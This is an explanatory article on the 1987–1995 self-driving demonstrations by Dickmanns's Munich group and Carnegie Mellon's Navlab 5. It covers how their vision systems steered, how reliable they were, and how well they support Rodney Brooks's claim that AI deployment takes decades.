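# The self-driving demonstrations of Dickmanns and Navlab, and what they say about how slowly AI is deployed

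## How did Ernst Dickmanns's vehicles drive themselves, and how far did they get?

A self-driving car uses a computer to steer, accelerate and brake, and cameras or other sensors to observe the road. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, and his group ran a van under computer control on an autobahn at 96 km/h. In 1995 their sedan drove itself for most of a trip from Munich to Odense, Denmark, and back. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites these drives to argue that a working demonstration comes decades before reliable use at scale. How well they support his argument depends on which parts of the driving the computer did and which parts a person at the wheel still did.

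Engineers split driving into two control tasks. Lateral control means steering to keep the vehicle in its lane or move it to another. Longitudinal control means using the throttle and brakes to keep speed and distance. A system can handle one without the other. As Dickmanns explained in *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* (1986), the driver's job depends greatly on which tasks the system handles. If the computer only keeps the vehicle in its lane at a constant speed, the driver must still watch for obstacles and slow down for curves and traffic. Once the vision system also checks the lane ahead and works the throttle and brakes, the driver becomes a passenger for that part of the trip, unless something comes up that the system cannot interpret.

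On public roads, Dickmanns's vehicles always carried a safety driver, a person at the wheel who watches the system and takes over when it fails. An intervention is when a person takes over from the system or corrects it. A reset restarts the vision system after it has lost track of the road. Either the software or a person can trigger a reset, so the number of resets can differ from the number of interventions.

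A demonstration is a run by a system's developers, under conditions they chose, that shows the system can do a task. Deployment is regular use by customers other than the developers, and it is at scale when it makes up a noticeable share of all such use. Dickmanns's drives were demonstrations, and he saw them that way. In the 1986 paper he wrote that the introduction of autonomous guidance was "one or two decades away", and he thought mass production might be more than one vehicle generation off.

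### The 4-D method

Dickmanns came to computer vision from aerospace. By his own account in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015), a review of the group's work, he estimated in the 1970s that microprocessors would become ten times faster every four to five years, and that within a few decades computers would be able to interpret video in real time. He picked the autobahn as the first road because it is visually simple, with standard curves, marked lanes, and no crossings or pedestrians. The group bought a five-ton van in 1984 and named it VaMoRs, a German abbreviation for an experimental vehicle for autonomous mobility and computer vision.

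Most computer vision researchers of the time tried to reconstruct the scene from each image and then compare successive reconstructions to work out how things had moved. This took many seconds or even minutes per image, and subtracting one noisy reconstruction from another amplified the noise. Dickmanns's software instead kept a running model of the road and the vehicle in three dimensions of space plus time (hence "4-D") and used each new image only to correct the model.

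The road model came first. German high-speed roads consist of clothoids, curves whose curvature (one divided by the radius) changes linearly with distance. If l is the distance ahead of the vehicle, then

C(l) = C0 + C1·l

where C0 is the curvature at the vehicle and C1 is the rate at which it changes. On flat ground these two numbers describe the shape of the road ahead. For gentle curves, integrating twice gives the sideways shift of the lane at distance l, roughly C0·l²/2 + C1·l³/6. On a bend of 1,000 m radius, for instance, the lane 30 m ahead lies about 45 cm to one side of a straight line. The road's compass direction and map position do not matter for staying in the lane, so the model leaves them out. In *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, a page on its website Dyna-Vision, the group names this compact description as a key to its success and points out a second benefit. At speed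 V, the curvature under the wheels changes at the rate C1·V, so the shape of the road turns into an equation in time, of the kind control engineers already used for the motion of the vehicle.

The software then predicted what the next image would show. It kept a list of quantities, the state x, which included the two curvature numbers, the vehicle's offset from the lane center and its heading relative to the road. From the speed, the steering angle and its last estimate of x, it calculated x*, the state it expected when the next image arrived. It then used x* and the camera's geometry to work out where the lane edges should appear in the image and at what slant.

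The software looked for edges only in small areas of each image. Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, observed that most features move by no more than one or two pixels between successive video images, so a small search area is enough. The group's hardware cut windows of 32 by 32 pixels out of the incoming video signal and ignored the rest.

The edges never turned up exactly where the model put them, and a Kalman filter used the difference to correct the estimate. A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements. In its usual notation the correction is

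x̂ = x* + K·(y − h(x*))

The new estimate x̂ equals the prediction plus a share of the prediction error. Here y is the set of measured edge positions, h(x*) is the set of positions the model predicted, and K is the gain, a matrix that sets how far each error shifts each quantity in the state. The filter computes K from the uncertainty of the prediction, the noise in the measurements and the sensitivity of each edge position to each quantity. An error close to the vehicle mostly shifts the estimate of the vehicle's offset in the lane, while an error far ahead has more effect on the estimate of curvature. A dissertation from the group still used this scheme a decade later, with separate models for the vehicle's motion and the road (Behringer, 1996, *Visuelle Erkennung und Interpretation des Fahrspurverlaufes durch Rechnersehen für ein autonomes Straßenfahrzeug*).

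The controller steered by comparing the vehicle's estimated state with the desired one. It multiplied each difference, such as being too far left or pointing slightly right, by a fixed gain and turned the wheel accordingly. For a lane change, it played back a stored sequence of steering movements and used the same feedback to correct any drift from the planned path.

Processing only small windows of each image saved a lot of computation. Dickmanns and Graefe put a full image at roughly 100,000 pixels and cited an estimate of 1,000 operations per pixel for dividing an image into its parts by conventional means. At that rate, each image would take 100 million operations, to be completed in about 50 milliseconds. An Intel 8086 processor of the time managed less than a million operations per second. Six windows of 32 by 32 pixels hold only about 6,000 pixels, and the software searched them for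 a few specific edges. It also stored no earlier images, because the state estimate already summarized what they had shown. Shortening the time between images reduced the work further, because the scene changed less and the software had a smaller area to search. With one image every 80 milliseconds, a van at 96 km/h moves about two meters between images.

A system that examines only a few small regions for expected features can miss anything it has no model for. Dickmanns and Graefe acknowledged that it was not yet clear which features would reveal obstacles, and they recommended starting with simple scenes such as an empty freeway.

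### VaMoRs near Dingolfing, 1987

The group used an empty motorway. Dickmanns wrote in his 2015 review that the head of the motorway authority in southern Bavaria had offered them a new section of more than 20 km near Dingolfing, which was still closed to the public because a bridge was late. The surface was finished, but some lane markings were missing. Press accounts also describe a section that had not yet opened, and the group's 1992 paper in the proceedings of the *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*, a photogrammetry conference, mentions "an empty Autobahn". *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) calls the road a "free stretch of Autobahn", which could suggest an ordinary motorway on a quiet day, but "free" here means free of traffic because the road had not opened.

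On this road, in the spring and summer of 1987, Dickmanns's colleague Alfred Zapp and his coworkers raised the van's speed to 96 km/h, the most its engine could deliver. Dickmanns estimated that the van went about ten times as fast as any other vision-guided vehicle of the day. The computer, an ordinary PC with an Intel 80286 processor plus a set of 8086 boards, controlled both steering and speed. In 1988, Dickmanns and Graefe reported that VaMoRs had driven the whole route several times in various kinds of weather.

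The 1987 runs showed that a computer could follow a marked road at highway speed with no other cars present. A year later, on a Daimler-Benz test track, a bus with the group's vision system braked from 40 km/h and stopped for an obstacle the size of a garbage can.

### Paris, 1994

For PROMETHEUS, a seven-year European research program of car makers and universities, Daimler-Benz had planned to steer cars along cables buried in the road. Dickmanns argued for cameras instead, and the results of the 1987 Dingolfing runs helped persuade the other participants.

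Permission to drive among other cars took longer. In the second part of *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, Dickmanns recounts that VaMoRs began tests in public traffic in 1992, which was possible only because the van had a military license plate and needed no civil permit. The responsible officer agreed only after watching the work for six years, and the rules forbade anyone to run such a test alone.

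For the program's final demonstration, near Charles de Gaulle airport in October 1994, the group and Daimler-Benz each fitted out a Mercedes 500 SEL sedan. The Munich car, VaMP, had four small black-and-white cameras, two facing forward and two facing back, and up to 60 transputers, European processors designed to work in networks. With guests on board, the two cars kept their lane at up to 130 km/h (the French limit) in normal three-lane traffic, followed slower vehicles at a distance that depended on speed, and changed lanes. VaMP could track up to five other vehicles in front and five behind.

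The software and the safety driver shared the work of changing lanes. The software checked through the rear cameras that the next lane was free and picked the moment. The driver then looked for himself and switched on the turn signal to approve, and the car changed lanes. Once, VaMP had begun to pull out from behind a bus when the bus moved left too. The car eased off the throttle, followed the bus in the middle lane, and passed it after the driver approved a second lane change, into the left lane.

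Dickmanns says such maneuvers worked only in favorable surroundings and light. The most distinctive sign of another vehicle turned out to be the dark patch underneath it. Dyna-Vision reports a total of more than 1,000 km driven around Paris without an accident. Safety drivers were there to prevent accidents, so this is a weaker claim than 1,000 km without an intervention.

### Munich to Odense, 1995

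In the summer of 1995 Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab 5 crossed the United States with automated steering but not automated speed control. Dickmanns's group responded in November by driving VaMP to a project meeting in Odense with both automated. The group also wanted to collect statistics on where the system failed.

Since Paris, PowerPC 601 processors, each about ten times as fast as a transputer, had taken over detecting other vehicles, and the system now processed 25 images per second, twice the earlier rate. But the new version used only the forward cameras. According to Dyna-Vision's *Phase a) PROMETHEUS 1993*, the car's standard crew was a safety driver, "always in charge", and a computer operator in the back. In *A compact vision system for road vehicle guidance* (1996), Maurer, Behringer and other members of the group described the system as intelligent cruise control.

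The group's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* (Dyna-Vision) reports that VaMP usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h. It rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the center of its lane. It made more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver triggered every one, and the car had no rear vision to check for traffic coming from behind. The 1995 drive was therefore less autonomous in changing lanes than the one in Paris.

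VaMP reached its top speed on a lightly used stretch of road across the Lüneburg Heath in northern Germany. The group usually gives the speed as 180 km/h, although Dyna-Vision's *Achievements with test vehicle VaMP 1994* gives 175. VaMP could observe road and traffic up to about 100 m ahead. At 180 km/h a car covers that distance in two seconds, and even hard braking, at 8 m/s², takes more than 150 m to stop it. The car could follow the lane at that speed but could not have stopped for something it had only just detected, so the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles. The recorded speed profile includes a manual interruption near the maximum, and Dickmanns suggests that the safety driver may not have trusted the range of the vision system.

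VaMP drove more than 100 km without interruption five times. The longest stretch was about 158 km, according to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber in *Prof. Schmidhuber's highlights of robot car history*; the group rounds it to 160. Between these long stretches were many short ones. Retellings of the drive often include a mean of about 9 km between resets, which is less well documented than the other figures but compatible with this pattern.

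Published distances range from 1,600 to 1,800 km, largely because they count different things. Behringer and Maurer (1996), in *Results on visual road recognition for road vehicle guidance*, reported more than 1,600 km of autonomous driving from Munich to Odense and back. Schmidhuber puts the autonomous distance at 1,678 km, under a headline of 1,800 km. The well-known "95%" dates back to at least a 1997 conference paper by Dickmanns, *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, which says the car drove automatically for about 95 percent of a trip of about 1,600 km. The 1,600 km seems to be the total there, but in the later review Dickmanns counts more than 1,600 km as driven autonomously and applies the 95 percent to "the distance tried". The later version fits the other numbers better, because if 1,678 km is 95 percent, the team tried about 1,770 km. Some retellings give a total of 1,758 km, which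 would make the share 95.4 percent.

The 95 percent covers only the distance over which the team tried automatic driving. Munich and Odense are roughly 1,100 km apart by road, so the round trip must have been about 2,200 km, and the team apparently left several hundred kilometers of it out of the count. Within the counted distance, a person drove some 80 to 90 km.

Much of that was at construction sites. German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow and leave the old white lines in place, and the two look alike to a black-and-white camera. The system could not tell them apart and shut down. Automatic resets often worked on ordinary road, but at construction sites the system failed again after a reset, and the safety driver had to steer until the roadworks ended. Cars that cut in close ahead also caused trouble, because the cameras' field of view was too narrow to pick them up early and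 the distance estimate took too long to settle.

The group used these statistics to draw up six improvements for its next system. It wanted a wider field of view close to the car, stereo vision in a small part of that field that the system could aim, and a stronger telephoto lens to find obstacles early at high speed. It also wanted more robust tracking, using regions and corners of the image as well as edges, and color vision for yellow lane markings and traffic signs. In 1995 the safety driver still did much of the work of checking for errors, and the group concluded that, above all, the next system should judge the quality of its own results and detect its own errors at every level, from finding an edge in the image to choosing a maneuver.

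## What did Navlab 5's drive across America show about reliability?

On July 23, 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem left Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan that steered itself. Pomerleau was a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, and Jochem was a doctoral student there. Their van, a 1990 Pontiac Trans Sport, was the fifth in the institute's Navlab series of experimental vehicles. They arrived on July 31. According to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015), the computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent.

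The computer only steered. Pomerleau and Jochem worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*. They also had to avoid other cars, because the steering program calculated only the curve of the road and the van's position in its lane.

They had built the system in about four months for under $20,000. Delco, a car parts maker, had saved the van from being scrapped. A single 486-class computer did the processing, and an electric motor turned the steering wheel. The van had a GPS receiver, but civilian GPS was too imprecise to steer by and there were no suitable maps, so they used it only to measure speed. No one sponsored the whole trip, and the two sold $10 T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels.

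The researchers wanted to show that automated highway driving was practical and to collect data. Their steering program, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), was only a few months old and had been used on few roads outside western Pennsylvania. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalled being "fairly confident it could work better than 90 percent of the time". The researchers had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, and sometimes because of low sun or shadows. Neither Jochem's article nor the university's gives the number of interventions or the longest stretch between them.

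### How RALPH steered

RALPH replaced a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which learned to steer from examples of a person driving. Pomerleau (1990) got the training time below five minutes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, and by 1995 it was about two. ALVINN could follow whatever features the road had, including oil spots and ruts in the snow. But when the road's appearance changed, the network usually needed new training, and at 55 mph a van covers almost two miles in two minutes. Pomerleau gave up on ALVINN and started over around January 1995.

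Seventeen days before the trip, Pomerleau applied for a patent, *System and method for estimating lateral position*. The method it describes can use any visible feature, as ALVINN could, but does not need ALVINN's long training.

RALPH first turned part of the camera image into a view from above. It selected a trapezoid whose narrow top edge and wide bottom edge covered the same width of road. The top edge showed the road where the van would be in 2.5 seconds, which at 60 mph is 220 feet (67 m) ahead. The program then averaged blocks of pixels to shrink the trapezoid to a grid of about 32 columns by 30 rows. In this view, the edges of a straight road run parallel instead of converging toward the horizon.

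Next it estimated the road's curvature. It tried nine radii: the one that had worked best on the previous image and four on either side. For each radius, it slid every row of the grid sideways to undo the shift that such a curve would cause. At distance d on a curve of radius r, the shift is roughly d²/2r. With a radius of 6,000 feet, the row that shows the road 220 feet ahead moves by 4 feet, and the row at 110 feet by 1 foot.

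The right radius straightens the road's features, and RALPH had a quick test for straightness. It added up the brightness in each column. When a lane line runs straight up the grid, its bright pixels fall in one or two columns and the totals jump sharply there, while a line that is still bent spreads its brightness over many columns. The program summed the five largest jumps for each radius and kept the radius with the highest sum. If the best radius was at the end of the range, the program tried more values beyond that end.

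The column totals for the winning radius form a brightness profile across the road. RALPH compared this with a template, a stored profile of the road with the van centered in its lane. It shifted the new profile left and right, a centimeter at a time in the patent's example, to find the best match. If the best match came after a shift of 2 cm to the right, the van was 2 cm left of center. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* explains that the program combined the curvature and the offset into a steering command. RALPH could instead use the same result to warn a human driver who drifted out of the lane.

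RALPH had to update its template as the road's appearance changed. While the template matched well, RALPH mixed in 1 percent of each new profile, which was enough to follow slow changes in daylight. It also built a second template from the top of the grid, which showed the road farthest ahead. Each new profile counted for about 25 percent of this template, so eight images were enough to replace 90 percent of its old contents. When the match suddenly became poor, for example at the edge of a dark shadow, RALPH searched a library of stored templates and then tried the second template, which already described the surface the van was driving onto.

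The failures on the trip are consistent with how the method works. Fresh asphalt without markings has few lines to straighten, so every radius scores badly. Low sun can wash lines out, and shadows can add edges that do not follow the road. A new template helps little when the image has no usable lines. Pomerleau noted that a low score could be a sign that the system should not be relied on. This is a simple form of the self-checking that Dickmanns's group put first on its own list after Odense.

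### Comparing the two drives of 1995

Jochem remembered only two groups in the world working on self-driving cars at the time, his own and "one German university". The two groups had started separately, and Dickmanns (2002) wrote that researchers on each side of the Atlantic learned of the other side's work only in 1985.

| | VaMP, Munich to Odense and back | Navlab 5, Pittsburgh to San Diego |
|---|---|---|
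| What the computer controlled | Steering, throttle and brake | Steering |
| Distance under computer control | More than 1,600 km (1,000 miles) | 2,797 miles (4,500 km) |
| Share of the distance | About 95% of what the team tried | 98.2% of the whole trip |
| Longest stretch | About 158 km (98 miles) | Not stated |
| What people did | Triggered lane changes, watched for distant obstacles, steered through roadworks | Worked throttle and brake, took the wheel when RALPH failed |

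Dyna-Vision gives the American distance as more than 5,000 km, which is too high, since the whole trip came to about 4,585 km.

The two percentages are not comparable because they measure different things. If a mile counts only when the computer handles both steering and speed, Navlab 5's share is zero. VaMP also had trouble with cars that cut in close ahead, whereas on Navlab 5 a person braked for them. Navlab 5's share covers the whole trip, while VaMP's leaves out several hundred kilometers. VaMP's share of the full round trip would be about three quarters, although that unfairly counts stretches on which nobody switched the system on.

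The share of the distance driven automatically is also a poor measure of how often a system fails. People steered Navlab 5 for 52 miles. If they did so a mile at a time, they intervened about once every 54 miles of automatic steering. If each intervention lasted a tenth of a mile, they intervened ten times as often, about once every 5 miles, but the automatic share would still be 98.2 percent.

### How much a few thousand miles can prove

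VaMP has at least a rough failure rate, since retellings of its Odense drive give a mean of 9 km (5.6 miles) between resets. For human drivers, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Injuries* (1996) lists 37,221 fatal crashes in 2.42 trillion vehicle-miles in 1995, or one per 65 million miles. Crashes that injured or killed someone happened about once per million miles. On rural interstates, the closest match to Navlab 5's route, there was one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

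Many of these crashes involved more than one vehicle, so the rate for a single car has to be calculated from the number of vehicles involved rather than the number of crashes. FMCSA's *Trends Table 6. All Motor Vehicle Fatal Crash Statistics, 1975-2019*, a later federal series, includes that number. By that count, the average vehicle in 1995 was in a fatal crash once every 43 million miles.

For VaMP to match American drivers without anyone at the wheel, no more than one reset in about 12 million (65 million divided by 5.6) could end in a fatal crash. Even if only one in a thousand did, the car would have a fatal crash every 5,600 miles. The 12 million figure doesn't measure how much more dangerous VaMP would have been on its own, because a reset doesn't always mean a crash would have followed. On a clear, straight road, the software could lose the lane for a moment and recover with no harm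 done.

Suppose instead that Navlab 5 had steered the whole way without a single failure. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, the rule of three. Let p be the chance of a failure on any given mile. If p is constant and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is the average number of failures per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So n miles without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. For 2,849 miles, that limit is about one failure per 950 miles. The real trip included failures, so it supports a weaker claim.

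In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, worked through the same problem for modern self-driving cars in their report *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence. The rule of three gives the same figure, which is about 96,500 trips from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes far more miles, because the test has to include enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock put the upper end at hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

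The formula also assumes that neither the system nor the roads change. Pomerleau and Jochem gathered their data to improve RALPH, and miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about a new one. A change of road matters just as much. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, described automated trucks that had driven over 800,000 km around a 2.9 km test oval in Nevada, following a buried cable. That is more than a hundred times the length of the Navlab trip, but it is almost no evidence of reliability on an ordinary highway. The testing did reveal faults that a short demonstration would have missed. Where the cable lay slightly out of place, the trucks swerved at the same spot on every lap and wore grooves in the pavement. Their weight also dragged the cable along its conduit until it snapped.

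### What the demonstrators expected

Pomerleau and Jochem presented RALPH as an aid to drivers, not a replacement for them. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) described it as a system that "helps automobile drivers steer". In the patent, Pomerleau wrote that RALPH's greatest short-term potential might be in warning drowsy or inattentive drivers. The company he and Jochem founded sold a version that warned commercial drivers when they left their lane.

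In 2015 Pomerleau told Carnegie Mellon University that in 1995 he and his colleagues had expected full autonomy in 10 to 20 years, which meant between 2005 and 2015. By then that period was ending, and he thought commercially available autonomous vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" away. He felt the old prediction had not been far off, but his new estimate implied a total wait of 25 to 30 years. His account of the 1995 forecast is also a recollection from two decades later. The forecast closely resembles the "one or two decades" that Dickmanns had written in 1986, so researchers apparently thought the goal was no nearer after nine years of progress.

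Navlab 5 automated steering but not speed, and for a while speed control looked easy to add. In August 1997, on car-pool lanes of Interstate 15 in San Diego, the Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated two sedans and two city buses that controlled both. All four used RALPH to follow the lane and radar to detect vehicles ahead. One sedan changed lanes, steered around a plastic construction barrel and stopped when obstacles blocked its way. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledged that they had arranged the scenario to make lane changes easy and had simulated the traffic that left the car no choice but to stop. The consortium behind the event had planned to build a final prototype and test it until 2002, but the US Department of Transportation shifted its priorities to driver warnings and other nearer-term results. The Carnegie Mellon group expected the department to reduce or postpone much of the work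 on full automation.

Jochem has since changed his mind about city driving. In *Todd Jochem on the evolution of autonomous vehicles*, an interview with Lindahl (2026), he said self-driving cars were "on par with human driving" in the cities where they operate and have been tested extensively. Five years earlier, he said, he would not have trusted one in a city, because he knew which hard problems remained. This is an expert's impression, not a finding based on crash counts. He now considers public acceptance the bigger obstacle, though he thinks rare situations still need technical work, such as the chairs that people in Pittsburgh put out in winter to reserve a parking space. He called these the last "0.00001%", which taken literally is one case in ten million. On the 1995 drive, he and Pomerleau had to steer for about one mile in every 55.

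## How does Rodney Brooks argue from these drives to slow deployment?

Rodney Brooks has worked on both research robots and commercial ones. He is an emeritus professor at MIT, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, and used to head its computer science and AI laboratory. He also co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, recalled spending the summer of 1979 at Stanford helping to test a self-driving cart that needed fifteen minutes to plan each meter of its path. Eight years later he heard a talk about Dickmanns's van. Since at least 2017 he has cited the van as evidence that people expect new technology far too soon.

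### The argument from 2017 to 2026

In his 2017 essay on seven deadly sins of predicting the future of AI, Brooks used the van to illustrate the seventh sin, misjudging the speed of deployment. Software companies can release a new version every hour because another copy costs almost nothing. Hardware costs money and stays in use for decades, and many cars sold in 2017 will still be on the road in 2040. Three decades after the first road demonstrations, self-driving cars had still not been deployed. He thought deployment might take "four or five or six decades from 1987", or until sometime between 2027 and 2047.

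The third sin in the essay helps explain why people expect otherwise. If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether one can eat it. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but not answer either question. Brooks argued that people wrongly make the same assumption about machines. VaMP's Odense drive is an example. A person who can drive 158 km of motorway without help can also get through roadworks, but VaMP could not.

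Brooks (2018) then proposed a rule for sorting technologies by how far off they are:

- If nobody has demonstrated it even in a laboratory, it is "a long, long way off". His example was the hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules traveling through tubes.
- If it exists only as prototypes, it is still a long way off.
- If versions of it are already in use at scale and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may arrive before too long, provided people want it. He considered electric cars and reusable rockets easy for this reason.

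By this rule, self-driving cars were prototypes in both 1987 and 2018, so the rule does not distinguish between cars separated by thirty years of progress. It also does not specify how many years deployment takes.

Brooks supplied numbers later. In an interview with Luckbox (2019), he put the time from a lab demonstration to a practical product at 30 years, again with the 1987 drive as his example. In 2024 Brooks made the schedule more exact in the third of his "three laws of robotics". A robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration before it works 99.9 percent of the time, and each further nine takes ten more years. The failure rate t years after the demonstration, from year ten onward, is then about

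10^−(2 + t/10)

Counted from 1987, the law gives a failure rate of one in a million tries in 2027 and one in a hundred million in 2047. It does not define a try, though, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as one. If a try is one mile, the 2027 figure is roughly the rate at which Americans had injury crashes in 1995, and the 2047 figure is the rate of fatal crashes on rural interstates.

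In a September 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Rodney Brooks cited the Munich drive of 1987 and the Carnegie Mellon drive of 1995. People see a demo, he said, "and they overgeneralize and say, we must be almost there". He described a test car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, that had stopped across a crosswalk near his house because a woman was standing two feet away. Brooks could see at a glance that she was trying to unlock her own car and would not step into the road. The test car didn't move, and a man with a stroller had to leave the crosswalk to get around it. Fridman replied that critics and supporters of self-driving cars both rely too much on anecdotes. He added that machine learning had kept handling more of the rare cases than he had thought possible.

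Brooks calls such cases the long tail, meaning the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to make a system fail. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Om Malik, quoted in FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), he said the long tail was why self-driving cars still operated only in small areas. He wrote in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that such cases take decades to find and fix unless developers carefully limit where and how a system operates.

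Brooks (2026) published the latest version of his argument in August, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which separates four processes that he thinks people confuse. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid lab demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build very quickly, though he gave no figure. Going from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

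These figures do not all measure the same interval. The 2019 figure of 30 years runs from a lab demonstration to a practical product, while the 2026 figure of 20 or more years starts only once that product exists. VaMoRs was a research van with an engineer on board that nobody could have sold as a self-driving vehicle. By the 2026 definitions, much of the time since 1987 went into research and engineering, so it is weak evidence of how long adoption takes.

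### The premises, and two conclusions

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. In 1987 and 1995, research vehicles drove themselves at highway speed.
2. More than thirty years later, driverless cars still make up a tiny share of traffic.
3. A demonstration covers conditions that its developers chose. Regular service has to cope with the long tail, and it also needs factories, support staff and willing customers.
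4. People who watch a demonstration credit the machine with the general competence of a person who could do the same thing.
5. Other technologies have taken about as long.

The weak conclusion is that a working demonstration does not show that deployment is near. Premises 1 and 2 provide a clear counterexample, and one is enough. Premise 3 explains the delay, and premise 4 explains why it surprises people. The strong conclusion, that deployment at scale usually takes decades, also needs premise 5.

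The two drives support premise 1, with some corrections, and provide the starting date for premise 2. They also give some support to premise 3, since VaMP's failures came largely from things like yellow lane markings and cars cutting in, which an empty road in 1987 did not have.

The evidence for premise 4 has to come from elsewhere. CleanTechnica's *1987 Self-Driving Technology* (2019) reproduces a promise, apparently from 1987, that cars would take over all of the driver's functions "as soon as 1995". The project it described relied on roadside transmitters, so the optimism did not come from watching Dickmanns's van. Better evidence comes from Brooks (2026), whose *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* lists twenty forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Dickmanns and Pomerleau, engineers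 who built the cars, were more careful. Both expected a wait of ten or twenty years, which was also too short.

The drives do not support premise 5, because both belong to the history of one technology, but Brooks has offered other cases. *Deployment at scale takes decades* describes a method for robot map-making that Brooks and a French team invented independently and presented at the same conference in 1985. As a robot wanders, its estimate of its own position drifts. When it recognizes a place it has visited before, it can correct both that estimate and the map it has made since it was last there. The method took about thirty years to start becoming practical. In 2018 Brooks gave the example of IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system. Engineers had defined it by 1996, but at the end of 2017 it carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type.

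These delays are real, but they have quite different causes. Map-making by camera had to wait for cheap processors, while IPv6 had no technical obstacle. Brooks also picked the cases knowing how they had turned out. A fairer test would list everything researchers demonstrated in a year such as 1985 and check how much of it reached wide use, and when. Brooks does report a case of fast deployment that he had not foreseen. SpaceX increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38 percent a year for eight years. This growth still fits his 2018 rule, which counted reusable rockets as the easy kind of technology. The strong conclusion is therefore more plausible for technologies that exist only as prototypes than for technology in general.

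### Errors in his account of the drives

Brooks gets several details wrong. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote that the van drove 20 km at 90 km/h on "a public freeway". In the 2021 interview he added that there was other traffic. But the road was still closed to the public, and the van reached 96 km/h.

Brooks told Malik that Dickmanns took his truck to Paris and that an autonomous vehicle drove around the city in 1990. The Paris demonstration was in 1994 and used sedans instead of the van. Journalists have told the story even less accurately. The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) says that Dickmanns's car "began motoring across Europe in 1987", eight years before the drive to Denmark.

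Brooks's most serious mistake is in his account of the American drive. He wrote in 2017, and repeated in 2021, that Carnegie Mellon's minivan crossed the country with "no feet on pedals", but Pomerleau and Jochem worked the pedals the whole way. Brooks did concede to Fridman that the car had not done 100 percent of the trip by itself.

Nearly all of these errors make the demonstrations look earlier or more complete than they were, and so make the wait that followed look longer. They don't undermine the weak conclusion, because a van on an empty road is, if anything, a clearer case of a demonstration that leaves out most of the job.

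The strong conclusion depends a good deal on which demonstration one counts from. By Brooks's own account, Waymo (Google's self-driving company) was running what looked and felt like an ordinary taxi service without drivers in San Francisco by the end of 2024. That was 37 years after Dingolfing and 30 after Paris. It was 17 years after the DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007, a US government contest in which robotic cars dealt with other traffic on a closed course, and only about 7 after Waymo began sending unoccupied cars onto public roads in Phoenix. The delay is shorter for demonstrations that more closely resemble the eventual service. It was decades for the drives Brooks cites, but someone who saw the Phoenix cars in 2017 and expected to wait decades for a service would have been wrong.

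### His dated forecasts

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than". The ones about taxis were these:

| Prediction | No earlier than | His later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2022 (2021 in his 2026 posts) | Had not happened by the end of 2023, because people were still intervening |
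| Such services in 10 major cities, using cars that also work with human drivers | 2025 | Too optimistic: dual use is unlikely before 2050 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Marked correct in July 2026 |
| A service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo's looks like one, but with people in the loop |
| Service on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

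In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks's only new comment on this list was about Waymo, which planned to expand from five cities to ten that year. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50 cities before the date he had predicted, which he thought unlikely. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he closed that forecast early as a success, although he had made it harder to meet by agreeing to count services with remote operators.

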